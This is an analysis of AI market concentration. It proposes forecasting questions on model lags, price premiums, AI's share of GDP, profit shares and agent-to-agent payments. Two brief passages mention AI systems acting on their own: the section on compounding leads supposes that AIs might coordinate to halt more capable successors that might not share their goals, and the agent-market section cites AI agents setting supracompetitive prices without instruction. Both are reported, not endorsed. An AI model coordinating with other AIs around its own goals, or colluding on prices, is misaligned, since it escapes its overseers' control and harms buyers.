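> What will be the average lag of open-weight models behind closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2027? The possible answers are under 120 days, 120 to 209 days, 210 to 299 days, and 300 days or more. For the last day of each month, the resolver finds the highest score among open-weight models released by that day. The lag is the number of days since the release of the first closed model with a higher score, or zero if there is no such model. The answer is the average of the twelve lags, rounded to the nearest day. Scores, release dates and accessibility come from Epoch AI's public ECI table as of 31 January 2028. If the table gives no accessibility for a model, it counts as open-weight if its developer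 offered the weights for public download by the day for which the lag is measured. If Epoch has replaced the ECI with an index it describes as the successor, the resolver uses that index. If Epoch has not updated the table since 30 September 2027, the question is void. Forecasts close on 31 December 2026.

Epoch's average of six months for early 2026 falls in the second range, and the nine months Tom's Hardware suggests falls in the third. Monthly readings reduce the effect of timing, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The rule about missing entries covers models such as GLM-5.1, for which the May table did not list accessibility.

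### A question about the price premium

No public data series on cost per completed task is updated often enough to resolve a question, so the version below uses list prices for a fixed basket of tokens. A large share of the basket is cached input because AI agents reread the same material many times. At spring 2026 prices, the basket would have cost $5.34 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $5.85 with GPT-5.4 mini.

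> Will the price premium of the leading closed model be higher during 2027 than at the end of 2026? The premium is the price of a basket of tokens from the closed model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, divided by the median price of the same basket from the three highest-scoring open-weight models from different developers. The basket contains one million tokens of new input, eight million of cached input and one million of output. A model counts only if its developer sells it to the public at a listed price per token in US dollars. Standard prices apply, without temporary or bulk discounts. If a developer lists no price for cached input, the price of new input applies. The question's author calculates the premium on 31 December 2026 and publishes it, with copies of the price pages, by 7 January 2027. The author repeats the calculation on the last day of March, June,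 September and December 2027. The question resolves yes if the premium is above its starting value on at least three of these four dates. It is void if fewer than three open-weight models qualify on any of the five dates. Forecasts close on 31 January 2027.

The question uses the ratio's starting value instead of a threshold chosen from past data because no regular record of the ratio exists. It uses the median so that one very cheap model can't determine the answer. Without the median, replacing GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the leading open-weight model would have multiplied the premium by almost 39 at AISI's prices. A yes would mean that the leader could charge relatively more than before, but forecasters would still have to work out whether its model had improved, its costs had risen or its rivals had cut their prices.

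## Data on AI's share of economic output

A lab could charge a high premium for its models and still account for a tiny part of the economy. The size of that part matters for polarity because Metaculus's singleton question depends on whether one AI system accounts for more than half of world output. Economists measure AI's share of output in several ways:

- AI developers' revenue, divided by gross domestic product (GDP)
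- value added by the industries that produce AI, meaning their sales minus what they buy from other companies
- investment in data centres, chips and related equipment, divided by GDP
- the value of the tasks that AI does

### Sales and value added

Suppose a power company sells $20 of electricity to a data centre. The data centre sells $60 of computing to an AI lab, the lab sells a $100 service to an insurer, and the insurer sells $300 of policies to households.

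| Company | Sales | Purchases from other companies | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Data centre | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| AI lab | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Insurer | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Total | $480 | $180 | $300 |

All the sales add up to $480, but households spent only $300. The total is too high because it includes the electricity four times, once in its own price and again in the price of everything made with it. Value added includes the electricity only once, so total value added is the $300 that households paid, which is this economy's GDP.

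If the AI industry consists of the data centre and the lab, its sales equal 53% of GDP and its value added equals 27%. If the lab bought the data centre, their combined sales would fall from $160 to $100, but their value added would still be $80. A measure based on sales could therefore fall as the industry became more concentrated.

Statisticians treat chips differently from electricity because chips last for years. They count a chip purchase as investment, then subtract any imports. If a data centre bought $50 of foreign chips, investment and imports would both rise by $50, and GDP would not change.

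### Current estimates

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) calculated an "AI GDP" for the United States, treating the AI industry as if it were a separate country that trades with the human economy. They used data centres' electricity consumption to estimate how many hours AI chips ran, then multiplied the hours by rental prices, which gave $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assumed that half of this went to training and research, and that developers earned 1.5 times the cost of the other half by selling services. After subtracting electricity and some wages, they got an AI GDP of $251 billion.

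Ordinary value added includes wages, but adding them back raises the total only to about $262 billion. The markup matters more, since AI GDP would be about $306 billion if developers earned twice the cost of the computing instead of 1.5 times. Korinek and McKelvey concede they know little about developers' margins. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.

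The table compares the available figures with US GDP, which The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* gives as about $31 trillion.

| Measure | Year and place | Amount | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI services | 2025, US | $164 billion | 0.5% | Korinek and McKelvey |
| AI GDP, close to value added | 2025, US | $251 billion | 0.8% | Korinek and McKelvey |
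| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | 2026, planned | $725 billion | 2.3% | Company results, through Exame |
| Tasks done by AI | – | No national estimate | – | – |

The revenue figure is estimated from computing costs, not company accounts. Other sources suggest a similar scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI developers account for a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output, a measure of sales. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*. Most of that amount doesn't appear in official GDP as AI output, because businesses buy AI to make other things.

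The capital spending figure comes from Exame's *O PIB da IA* (2026), which puts the increase over 2025 at 77%. The figure includes some spending unrelated to AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that Amazon, the largest spender, also builds warehouses, and that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. The figure also leaves out what technology companies spend on leasing data centres.

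Some published figures for AI's share of GDP are mostly forecasts. Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, criticised a Wall Street Journal chart of AI's potential share of GDP because it covered 2025 to 2032 and used estimates for six of those eight years.

### Share of output and share of growth

A small industry can account for much of a country's growth. If an industry makes up 1% of the economy and doubles in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth, which is half the total when the economy grows by 2%. Headlines about AI driving half of US growth are therefore compatible with an AI share of output below 1%.

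Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025 also vary widely, from zero to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review. The main disagreement is over imports. Computer equipment accounts for about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, so if all of it were imported, a $1 billion data centre would add only about $250 million to GDP. An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated AI's contribution at 39% for the first nine months of 2025, but told ColoradoBiz that this was probably the maximum, because it included software and research unrelated to AI.

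After subtracting some of the imports, Soto and colleagues estimated that AI investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculated that in the third quarter, computer and software investment added about as much to growth as computer and chip imports subtracted.

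Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, expect new data centres will soon add about as much to GDP by selling services as companies spent on building them. This depends on the data centres staying busy and prices holding up.

### The value of tasks

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) offers a possible way to value AI's work. It uses each occupation's median wage to assign a dollar value to AI's output on tasks from 44 occupations, then weights the occupations by their importance to GDP. Because these are benchmark tasks, a national figure would also require data on how often AI does each task at work.

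AI's measured share of economic output would depend on whether economists valued its work at the wage people would have earned for it or at the price the lab charged. If people would have charged $100 for the work and the lab charged $2, the output would be worth 50 times as much at the wage as at the price.

### Official statistics

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, has no category for AI. Its tables combine AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains how BEA could build a satellite account, a separate set of statistics for an activity that is spread across industries. Statisticians would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and trace the value added in each industry. They would probably need company filings or private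 data to estimate the AI shares, since new government surveys would take many years.

BEA used this approach for the digital economy, which made up 10.0% of US GDP in 2022. That category includes much more than AI, and the latest account listed on BEA's *Digital Economy* page ends in 2022.

In June 2026, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy by the end of the year (Arora 2026). BEA had apparently not published them by early December. Arora's description of AI production includes data centre construction, whose inclusion Highfill and colleagues treat as debatable, so the estimate could be larger or smaller depending on BEA's definition.

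The OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* estimates AI investment in the European Union rather than output. It uses patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics to work out how much spending in each category goes to AI.

### Falling prices and free use

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI services of a given quality falls by 94% a year. If customers used ten times as much AI after such a fall, they would spend 40% less on it. AI's share of GDP at current prices could therefore shrink while AI did far more work.

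Adjusting for quality creates the opposite problem. After this adjustment, Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year and reached $31 trillion in 2025 at 2023 prices. That is about the size of the entire US economy, but it doesn't measure AI's share of the economy, because the calculation applies 2023 prices to a quantity of AI that nobody would have bought at those prices. It also relies on benchmark scores, which may overstate how much more useful the models have become. A forecasting question should therefore use current prices for both AI output and GDP.

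Revenue data also miss services that people use for free. Korinek and McKelvey include the computing behind free use, but they value it as if users had paid 1.5 times its cost. Their $164 billion figure may therefore exceed what developers received.

### Adoption surveys

Business surveys measure how many businesses use AI, not how much work it does. Just over 21% of US businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by TechInformed. The survey's question changed in November 2025. In the EU, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a much higher figure, 69%, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

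The share of businesses that use AI is a poor measure of AI's share of output. If all businesses were the same size and 21% of them used AI for 2% of their work, AI would do about 0.4% of all work. If those businesses later used it for half their work, AI would do more than 10%, but the adoption rate would still be 21%. Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms use AI little or not at all.

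Adoption questions can also be too easy to forecast. In late 2025, just over 20% of US businesses expected to be using AI six months later, and the actual share was close to that.

### Who earns the income

AI's share of output does not show how many actors have power. Suppose AI makes up 20% of GDP. One lab earning 80% of that would earn 16% of GDP, while 50 companies splitting it equally would each earn 0.4%.

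Data on how AI's value added is divided among companies would be more informative than AI's total share of output. The largest company's share would show whether one company was pulling ahead, and the top three's combined share would show whether a small group was. The top ten's combined share would be less useful, because it would be close to 100% whether the market had one dominant lab or ten equal ones.

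No public source gives AI labs' shares of economic output. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Google and Meta don't disclose the profits of their AI research units, while OpenAI and Anthropic are private. A lab's value added also depends on how accountants treat training. Suppose a lab sells $20 billion of services and buys $25 billion of computing, including $15 billion for training. Its value added is minus $5 billion if all the computing counts as a running cost, but $10 billion if the trained model counts as an investment.

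Income from AI can also go to chipmakers and to businesses that use AI. According to Marciniak, Babina and colleagues found that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster, with the gains concentrated among larger firms.

### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Its effect on a forecast depends on how much of their income AI companies pay to workers. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the information and communication technology sector as a stand-in for AI. In 2020, the labour share in that sector was 1.8 to 8.3 percentage points lower than in the whole economy, across the United States, China and 15 EU countries. In the study's model, the labour share is set at 66% in AI and 70% overall.

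With those values, the national labour share would fall by less than one percentage point if AI grew from 1% to 20% of the economy. But in Korinek and McKelvey's figures, wages are about 4% of AI's value added, excluding the pay of researchers who develop the models. At that labour share, the same growth would reduce the national share by about 12.5 points. Neither calculation includes jobs that AI replaces in other industries.

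A falling labour share would not show whether the trajectory was unipolar or multipolar. Critch's production web has many companies and almost no workers, but a single dominant lab could also reduce the share of output paid as wages. The labour share is more useful for testing whether people are losing economic influence, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

### A question about the total

Statistical agencies revise national accounts after publishing them. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.4% for US growth in the third quarter of 2026, but BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%. Both are annual rates, so the revision changed the level of GDP by about 0.2%, too little to matter for AI's share.

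Changes in coverage are a bigger risk. The *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) starts in 1997 after an update, while most earlier editions started in 1987. The question below therefore uses BEA's first estimate for the year.

> What share of US GDP will AI production account for in 2027? The possible answers are under 1%, at least 1% but under 2%, at least 2% but under 4%, and 4% or more. The share is the value added of AI production divided by GDP, both in current prices. Value added comes from the experimental statistics on the AI economy from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), or from an account BEA describes as their successor. The resolver uses BEA's first estimate for the whole of 2027 and the latest GDP figure available on the day it is published. If BEA gives totals with and without data centre construction, the resolver uses the total with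 construction. If BEA has published no estimate for 2027 by 30 June 2029, the resolver uses the latest estimate of nominal US AI GDP for 2027 that Korinek or McKelvey has published by then. If there is none, the question is void. Forecasts close on 31 December 2026.

The ranges are based on Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for 2025. If AI GDP kept growing by about 145% a year and total GDP by 5%, AI's share would reach about 4.4% in 2027. If AI GDP grew by only 30% a year, the share would be about 1.2%. BEA's definition may differ from Korinek and McKelvey's, so forecasters should revise their estimates if BEA publishes a figure for an earlier year before the question closes.

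### A question about the division

Companies rarely publish value added, so this question uses operating profit, which is roughly value added minus wages and depreciation. Like value added, operating profit avoids double counting because each company deducts what it pays the other companies.

> Will the largest company's share of operating profit among major AI suppliers be higher in fiscal year 2027 than in the year before? The suppliers are Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, plus OpenAI and Anthropic if audited accounts for both years are public by 30 June 2028. Fiscal year 2027 is each company's latest fiscal year ending by 31 January 2028. The share is the largest operating profit divided by the sum of all the suppliers' operating profits, with losses counted as zero. Both years' figures come from the fiscal year 2027 annual report, including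 any restatement of the earlier year. A company that changes what a segment includes without restating the earlier year is left out of both years. Suppliers that merge count as one company from the fiscal year in which the merger is completed. The resolver also names the largest company in each year. The question is void if fewer than three suppliers remain. Forecasts close on 31 December 2026.

A yes would mean different things depending on which company is largest. If it were Nvidia, developers would have become more dependent on one supplier, but none of them would necessarily have gained on the rest. If it were OpenAI or Anthropic, that would be stronger evidence of a unipolar trajectory. Google is harder to judge because its cloud profit includes ordinary computing services but leaves out what AI earns for its search business.

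## Data on automation between firms

AI's share of output can grow while people still make every deal between companies. But in Critch's production web, companies' software makes deals with other companies' software. To tell whether an economy is moving that way, forecasters need to measure how much business AI agents do with one another on behalf of different firms.

### A definition with two sides

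Automation between firms is business between two organisations in which AI agents on both sides search, negotiate, order or pay without a person approving each step. If a manufacturer's agent compares trucking companies, agrees a price with one company's agent and books a truck, the deal counts. It doesn't count if an employee of the trucking company quotes the price or if a manager at the manufacturer approves each booking. People may still set budgets and rules in advance.

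Two older kinds of automation fall outside the definition. With electronic data interchange (EDI), companies' computers send each other orders and invoices in a fixed format, but people have usually chosen the supplier and negotiated the terms beforehand. In algorithmic trading, software decides what to buy and at what price, but it trades standard products, such as shares, on an exchange.

Electronic data interchange (EDI) and high-frequency trading, a fast form of algorithmic trading, spread at very different speeds. The US committee that sets EDI standards dates from 1979, yet many companies still take orders by email. High-frequency trading grew from a minor practice to a dominant one in roughly a decade. By January 2010, estimates typically put it at half of US stock trading or more, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

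One likely reason is the number of connections each system needed. Linking every pair of 50 buyers and 20 sellers takes 1,000 connections, while linking them all to one exchange takes 70. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language might avoid much of the set-up work that slowed EDI, but companies would still have to trust them with money. A forecaster could therefore expect agents to spread fastest where a shared platform already exists and the product is fairly standard, as in truck freight.

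### How agents pay

Several technology companies have published protocols, or shared technical rules, for how agents deal with one another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes two from Google. Agent2Agent covers messages between agents. The Agent Payment Protocol, which Google developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses digitally signed "mandates" to authorise purchases.

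The best public data come from a different protocol, x402. When a program requests paid data or computing from a website, the site replies with a price. The program signs a payment in USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. A third party called a facilitator then pays the transaction fee and submits the payment to a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments were worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. A rougher count found another 49.5 million payments on the Solana blockchain.

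These totals don't measure trade between agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the ledger doesn't distinguish x402 payments from other USDC transfers of the same technical type, so a count of those transfers is only an upper limit on x402 payments. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that a known x402 facilitator had submitted, which barely changed the number of payments but cut their value from $772 million to $44 million.

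### Payments that go in circles

The usual signs of fake trading, such as automatic payments at all hours in identical tiny amounts, are of little use here because real agents pay the same way. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of accounts. They traced which accounts had funded which others, then sorted the payments into three categories.

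| Category | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: no link found between payer and recipient | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

One group made 31.6 million payments, almost a quarter of the total, by sending money from 337 accounts to a central one. About 98% of the $415,765 that arrived there went back to the account that had funded the group, so the operation cost about $6,900. Groups have an incentive to do this because public rankings list services by number of payments, and some digital tokens are marketed on the volume of activity.

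Internal payments could be the bookkeeping of a platform that holds money for real customers, so they aren't necessarily fake. Some unattributed payments may not be genuine, and only $187,861 of their value reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue. The real market is therefore between $0.2 million and $20.3 million, a range too wide to establish a trend.

Extrapolating the raw count of payments would also have been misleading. Payments rose from about 4 million in October 2025 to 64 million in November, while the number of paying accounts fell by a third. The volume collapsed in January, when the largest facilitator began charging a fee per payment.

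Measures of concentration can mislead in the same way if they treat each address as a competitor. One facilitator handled 63.5% of payments, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) above 4,000. But that facilitator controlled many of the 129 addresses that facilitators used to submit payments, and counting each address separately gives an HHI of 292, which would indicate a very competitive market.

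Payments on Base didn't resemble a production web. Money mostly flowed one way, from a fleet of accounts to one central account. The 20 largest groups with this shape made 93% of all payments, and their central accounts had almost no payers in common.

### Card networks, surveys and messages

The x402 ledger doesn't identify companies, so it can't separate sales to firms from sales to individuals. Other sources might, but each has its own gap.

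| Measure | Who can publish it | Test or speculative activity | Sales to firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 payments | Anyone who reads the blockchain | Included, and most of the count | Not identified |
| Agent payments on card networks | The networks | Depends on whether they remove trials | Only if they separate business buyers |
| Surveys on agents in procurement | Statistical agencies, research firms | Pilots may count as use | Yes, but they cover one side |
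| Messages between agents | Operators of protocols and platforms | Included unless they remove it | Not identified |

Card networks have begun to build services for this market, and Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) promotes one called Agent Pay for Machines. Roberts (2026) reported in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard's head of product saw the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse as a "turning point" for agentic commerce. Personal agents shop for consumers, so rapid growth in their spending would not show that companies were automating their dealings with each other.

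Company surveys, including the general adoption surveys, usually ask what the company itself does. Suppose 30% of companies let agents buy for them and 30% let agents sell. If buyers and sellers met at random and traded equal amounts, agents would be on both sides of only 9% of deals. The actual share could be much higher if automated companies preferred to deal with one another, as they do in Critch's story. To measure it, a survey would also have to ask about the other side, and a buyer may not know whether it negotiated with a person.

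Message traffic is a poor measure of the number of deals. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, most models contacted only a few of the available businesses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. If companies switched to models that contact more businesses, traffic could multiply without any increase in purchases.

### Experiments with markets of agents

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated marketplace to see how agents behave when they trade. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses. The customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor that met certain requirements, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. They tested models available in 2025.

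Every model favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. This could concentrate the market if one seller is always the fastest, but sales would stay spread out if the fastest seller changes from one purchase to the next. The bias would also give sellers a reason to use the AI model that responds fastest.

Lengthening the list of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit (the value of what they bought minus what they paid) by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

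In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated trade between firms. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to ship, ranked their preferred carriers out of 20 every day for 30 days. Carriers had limited capacity and raised their prices when demand exceeded it. They followed formulas, so only the shippers were represented by AI agents.

On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. The top three carriers received an average of 79% of first choices. By the end of the month, their share had fallen to 42%, because full carriers turned loads away and their prices rose. Random choices would have given the top three about 18%. The average price nearly doubled during this correction.

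Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier on the first day. Mixing the three developers' models reduced the top three carriers' share only from 46% to 41% by the end of the month, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced that share to 29%. Concentration rose sharply with GPT and Gemini once agents could see more than about ten carriers, but with Claude it stayed low however long the list was. The platform that controls what agents see may therefore matter as much as the models.

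Other simulations also found concentration. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets with four sellers of expert services and four buyers, all played by GPT-5.1. Sales were much more concentrated than in an earlier experiment with people. Because every agent ran on the same model, the study can't show whether this came from using AI or from using only one model. *Market-Bench* (2026) found a "winner-take-most" pattern among 20 agents, but tested only one market set-up, over six rounds.

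Competition between agents doesn't guarantee competitive prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices settled near the competitive level less reliably in auctions between agents than in auctions between people. Ezaki and colleagues also cite research in which AI agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

All these experiments measure concentration among the traders. If every agent chose the same trucking company, trucking would become concentrated, but the AI industry might not.

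### Many firms, one model supplier

Many independent firms could also depend on a single AI lab. Suppose a manufacturer, a trucking company and an insurer each buy agents from a different software vendor, and all three vendors build on the same lab's model. The lab could raise the price for all of them, change how their agents behave, or cut them off. The firms might not know they share a supplier.

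Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small real example of trade between AI agents. In December 2025, agents acting for 69 Anthropic employees bought and sold the employees' belongings, with no human approval during the negotiations. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Although the agents represented many people, they all ran on Claude models.

In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker Claude model. When the stronger model sold an item, it got an average of $3.64 more than the weaker model got for the same item, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. Companies that track their costs would probably notice such losses sooner than employees selling used goods. They would then have a reason to switch to the best model, which would push more firms towards one supplier.

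A useful measure of this dependence would be the share of automated transactions whose two sides run on models from different developers. If buyers and sellers meet at random, the expected value is

cross-developer share = 1 − (b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …)

where b₁ is the first developer's share of buyers' agents and s₁ its share of sellers' agents. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% on both sides, the cross-developer share is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 62%. When the shares are the same on both sides, as here, this equals 1 − HHI/10,000. A lower observed figure would mean that agents deal with others from the same developer more often than chance predicts.

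Trade can depend on a single developer even when the cross-developer share is high. If one developer supplied every buyer and another supplied every seller, the share would be 100%, yet either could stop all trade. Statisticians should also publish each developer's reach, the share of transactions with its model on at least one side. In the example with three developers, the largest developer's model handles half of the buying and half of the selling, but its reach is 75%, because only a quarter of transactions have other developers' models on both sides.

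Open-weight models need separate treatment, because their developers can't cut users off. Agents that use several models need a rule, such as counting the model used to accept the final terms. The measure covers dependence on a supplier but not similar behaviour, since agents from different developers can make the same choices, as Ezaki and colleagues' simulation showed.

### A question that can be resolved now

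The x402 ledger can be used to resolve a question because nobody can withdraw the data. The question below excludes payments that accounts make to themselves, which are easy to identify. These made up about $23 million of the $44 million that Ling and colleagues counted over 280 days, leaving $21 million, or about $27 million a year.

> What will be the total value of x402 payments on the Base blockchain in 2027? The possible answers are under $10 million, $10 million to under $50 million, $50 million to under $250 million, and $250 million or more. An x402 payment is a USDC transfer on Base that produces an AuthorizationUsed event and is submitted by a listed facilitator. The listed facilitators are those on Allium's or x402scan's public list on 31 January 2028. If neither list is available, the resolver uses the copies the question's author saved on 31 December 2026. Payments from an address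 to itself do not count. Forecasts close on 31 December 2026.

A low total would be more informative than a high one. Payments between companies' agents are only part of the total, so a total under $10 million would show that companies hardly used this protocol on Base, though they might use another protocol. A total above $250 million could come from real trade or from another group of accounts sending money in circles, and someone would have to repeat Ling and colleagues' analysis to tell which.

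### A question that needs new data

No public series gives the cross-developer share. The x402 ledger doesn't record which model an agent uses, a card network can see a payment without knowing which models were involved, and a model developer may see only its own side of the transaction. A marketplace that hosts both buyers and sellers, such as a freight platform, could require each agent to declare its model, and the marketplace could publish the totals. Google and its partners could add the same declaration to the mandates in the Agent Payment Protocol. A statistical agency could then audit a sample of the declarations, since companies may not know which model their software vendor uses.

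> In 2028, what share of automated purchases between companies will have models from different developers on the two sides? The possible answers are under 25%, 25% to under 50%, 50% to under 75%, 75% or more, and no qualifying figure. A purchase is automated if AI agents on both sides agreed the terms and no person approved it. A qualifying figure comes from a payment network, a statistical agency, or the operator of a marketplace or agent protocol. It covers at least one million purchases in 2028, excludes purchases between companies with the same owner, and classifies each side by the developer of the model that accepted the terms. If several figures qualify, the one that covers the most purchases applies. If none is public by 30 June 2029, the answer is "no qualifying figure". Forecasts close on 31 December 2027.

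If buyers and sellers use the same mix of models and meet at random, a share of 50% corresponds to two equally large developers. The question includes "no qualifying figure" as an answer, rather than being voided if none is published, because a dominant supplier might have reasons to keep the data private.

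## Which signposts separate multipolar from unipolar trajectories

A cross-developer share of 70% should be less reassuring to someone who worries that a single lab will dominate if the same figure would often turn up in a world heading for a singleton. The likelihood ratio measures this by comparing how probable the figure is on multipolar and unipolar trajectories, and a forecaster can use it to update a probability.

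### Updating a forecast

The calculation is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a unipolar trajectory a 33% probability, matching Metaculus's singleton forecast of November 2025. Her odds are 0.33/0.67, or about 0.49. The other numbers in this example are invented.

At the end of 2027, a forecaster learns that several developers are still close together at the top. She thinks this had a probability of 0.7 on a unipolar trajectory and 0.9 on a multipolar one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.78. Her odds of a unipolar trajectory fall to 0.38, a probability of about 28%.

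Suppose instead she learns that one developer's lead has widened to a year. She gives this a probability of 0.4 on a unipolar trajectory and 0.05 on a multipolar one. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her odds of a unipolar trajectory rise to 3.9 and her forecast rises to about 80%.

| Observation | Probability if unipolar | Probability if multipolar | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
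|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers close together | 0.7 | 0.9 | 28% | 60% |
| A lead that widens to a year | 0.4 | 0.05 | 80% | 24% |

The first observation hardly changes her forecast because she expected it on either trajectory. The breakup of the leading group would change it more, to 60%. The second result depends heavily on the smallest number in the table. If she had given a year-long lead a probability of 0.10 on a multipolar trajectory, seeing that lead would have raised her forecast only to 66%.

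A plural market today is therefore weak evidence that the future will be multipolar. The market does look plural in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Under the invented numbers, this closeness lowers the probability of a unipolar trajectory by five points.

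Even five points may be too many, depending on when a decisive lead would open. If it opened only in the last few months, the field would look equally crowded on both trajectories until then, and the ratio would be close to one.

### Whether small leads compound

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, expects multipolar outcomes only if AI progress stays slow after AIs take over most AI research. He considers two faster possibilities. In one, AIs contribute little until they can do most of the research, then improve so quickly that the first lab to get there wins. In the other, AIs change the economy well before then, but small differences in research ability compound once AIs do most of the research.

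Larsen thinks slow progress is unlikely. He expects running AIs to take little compute compared with training them, so a lab could run many copies of its AI researchers, and they would find improvements that humans had missed. But AIs might choose to slow progress by agreeing not to build more capable successors, because the successors might not share their goals. Several AIs could then coexist.

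A lead can compound. Suppose two labs improve their algorithms along the same path, with the follower always six months behind. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so doubling it halves the computing power needed. The leader's advantage in efficiency is whatever it gained in the last six months.

| Path | Growth in years 1, 2 and 3 | Leader's advantage after year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
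|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 3×, 9×, 27× | 1.7× | 3× | 5.2× |
| Steady | 3×, 3×, 3× | 1.7× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| Slowing | 3×, 2×, 1.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The lag is six months in every cell, so a lead can become decisive even if the lag stays the same. Forecasters should track the gap in capability as well as the gap in time.

The opposing view is that leads will stay short because followers copy what works, computing power limits everyone, and rivals can raise money to catch up. Open-weight models have mostly matched closed ones within months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) begins its case for limits with the need to test new ideas on chips. It cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If a lab had a million AI researchers but no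 more chips than it has now, most of the researchers might be waiting to run their experiments.

Some parts of the work may also be much easier to automate than others. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one stage a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the other, total use falls by only about half. Progress would speed up only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". A lab could pull ahead during a spurt and then lose its lead when the gains ran out.

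Rival investment is the least certain of the three limits. A lab with better models earns more and can buy more chips, so it becomes harder to catch. In the model by Fogelson and colleagues, a lead on an open-ended measure persists when the follower's spending grows more slowly, so the short-lead view depends on investors continuing to fund the labs that are behind.

The two sides make different predictions through the end of 2028. If leads compound, the best ECI score should rise faster each year, and the gap in points between the first and second labs should grow. The leader would also have a reason to delay releases, because its best model might be more valuable for doing research than as a product. If leads stay short, several labs should automate their research at about the same time, progress should speed up until chips or data run short, and the top-ranked lab should keep changing.

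Both sides expect AI to do more AI research. They disagree about whether this will make progress much faster and whether one lab will get most of the gain.

### What the labs report about AI-run research

The two trajectories are most likely to diverge in AI research, because a lead there would affect the speed of later progress. That research is also hard to observe from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the labs.

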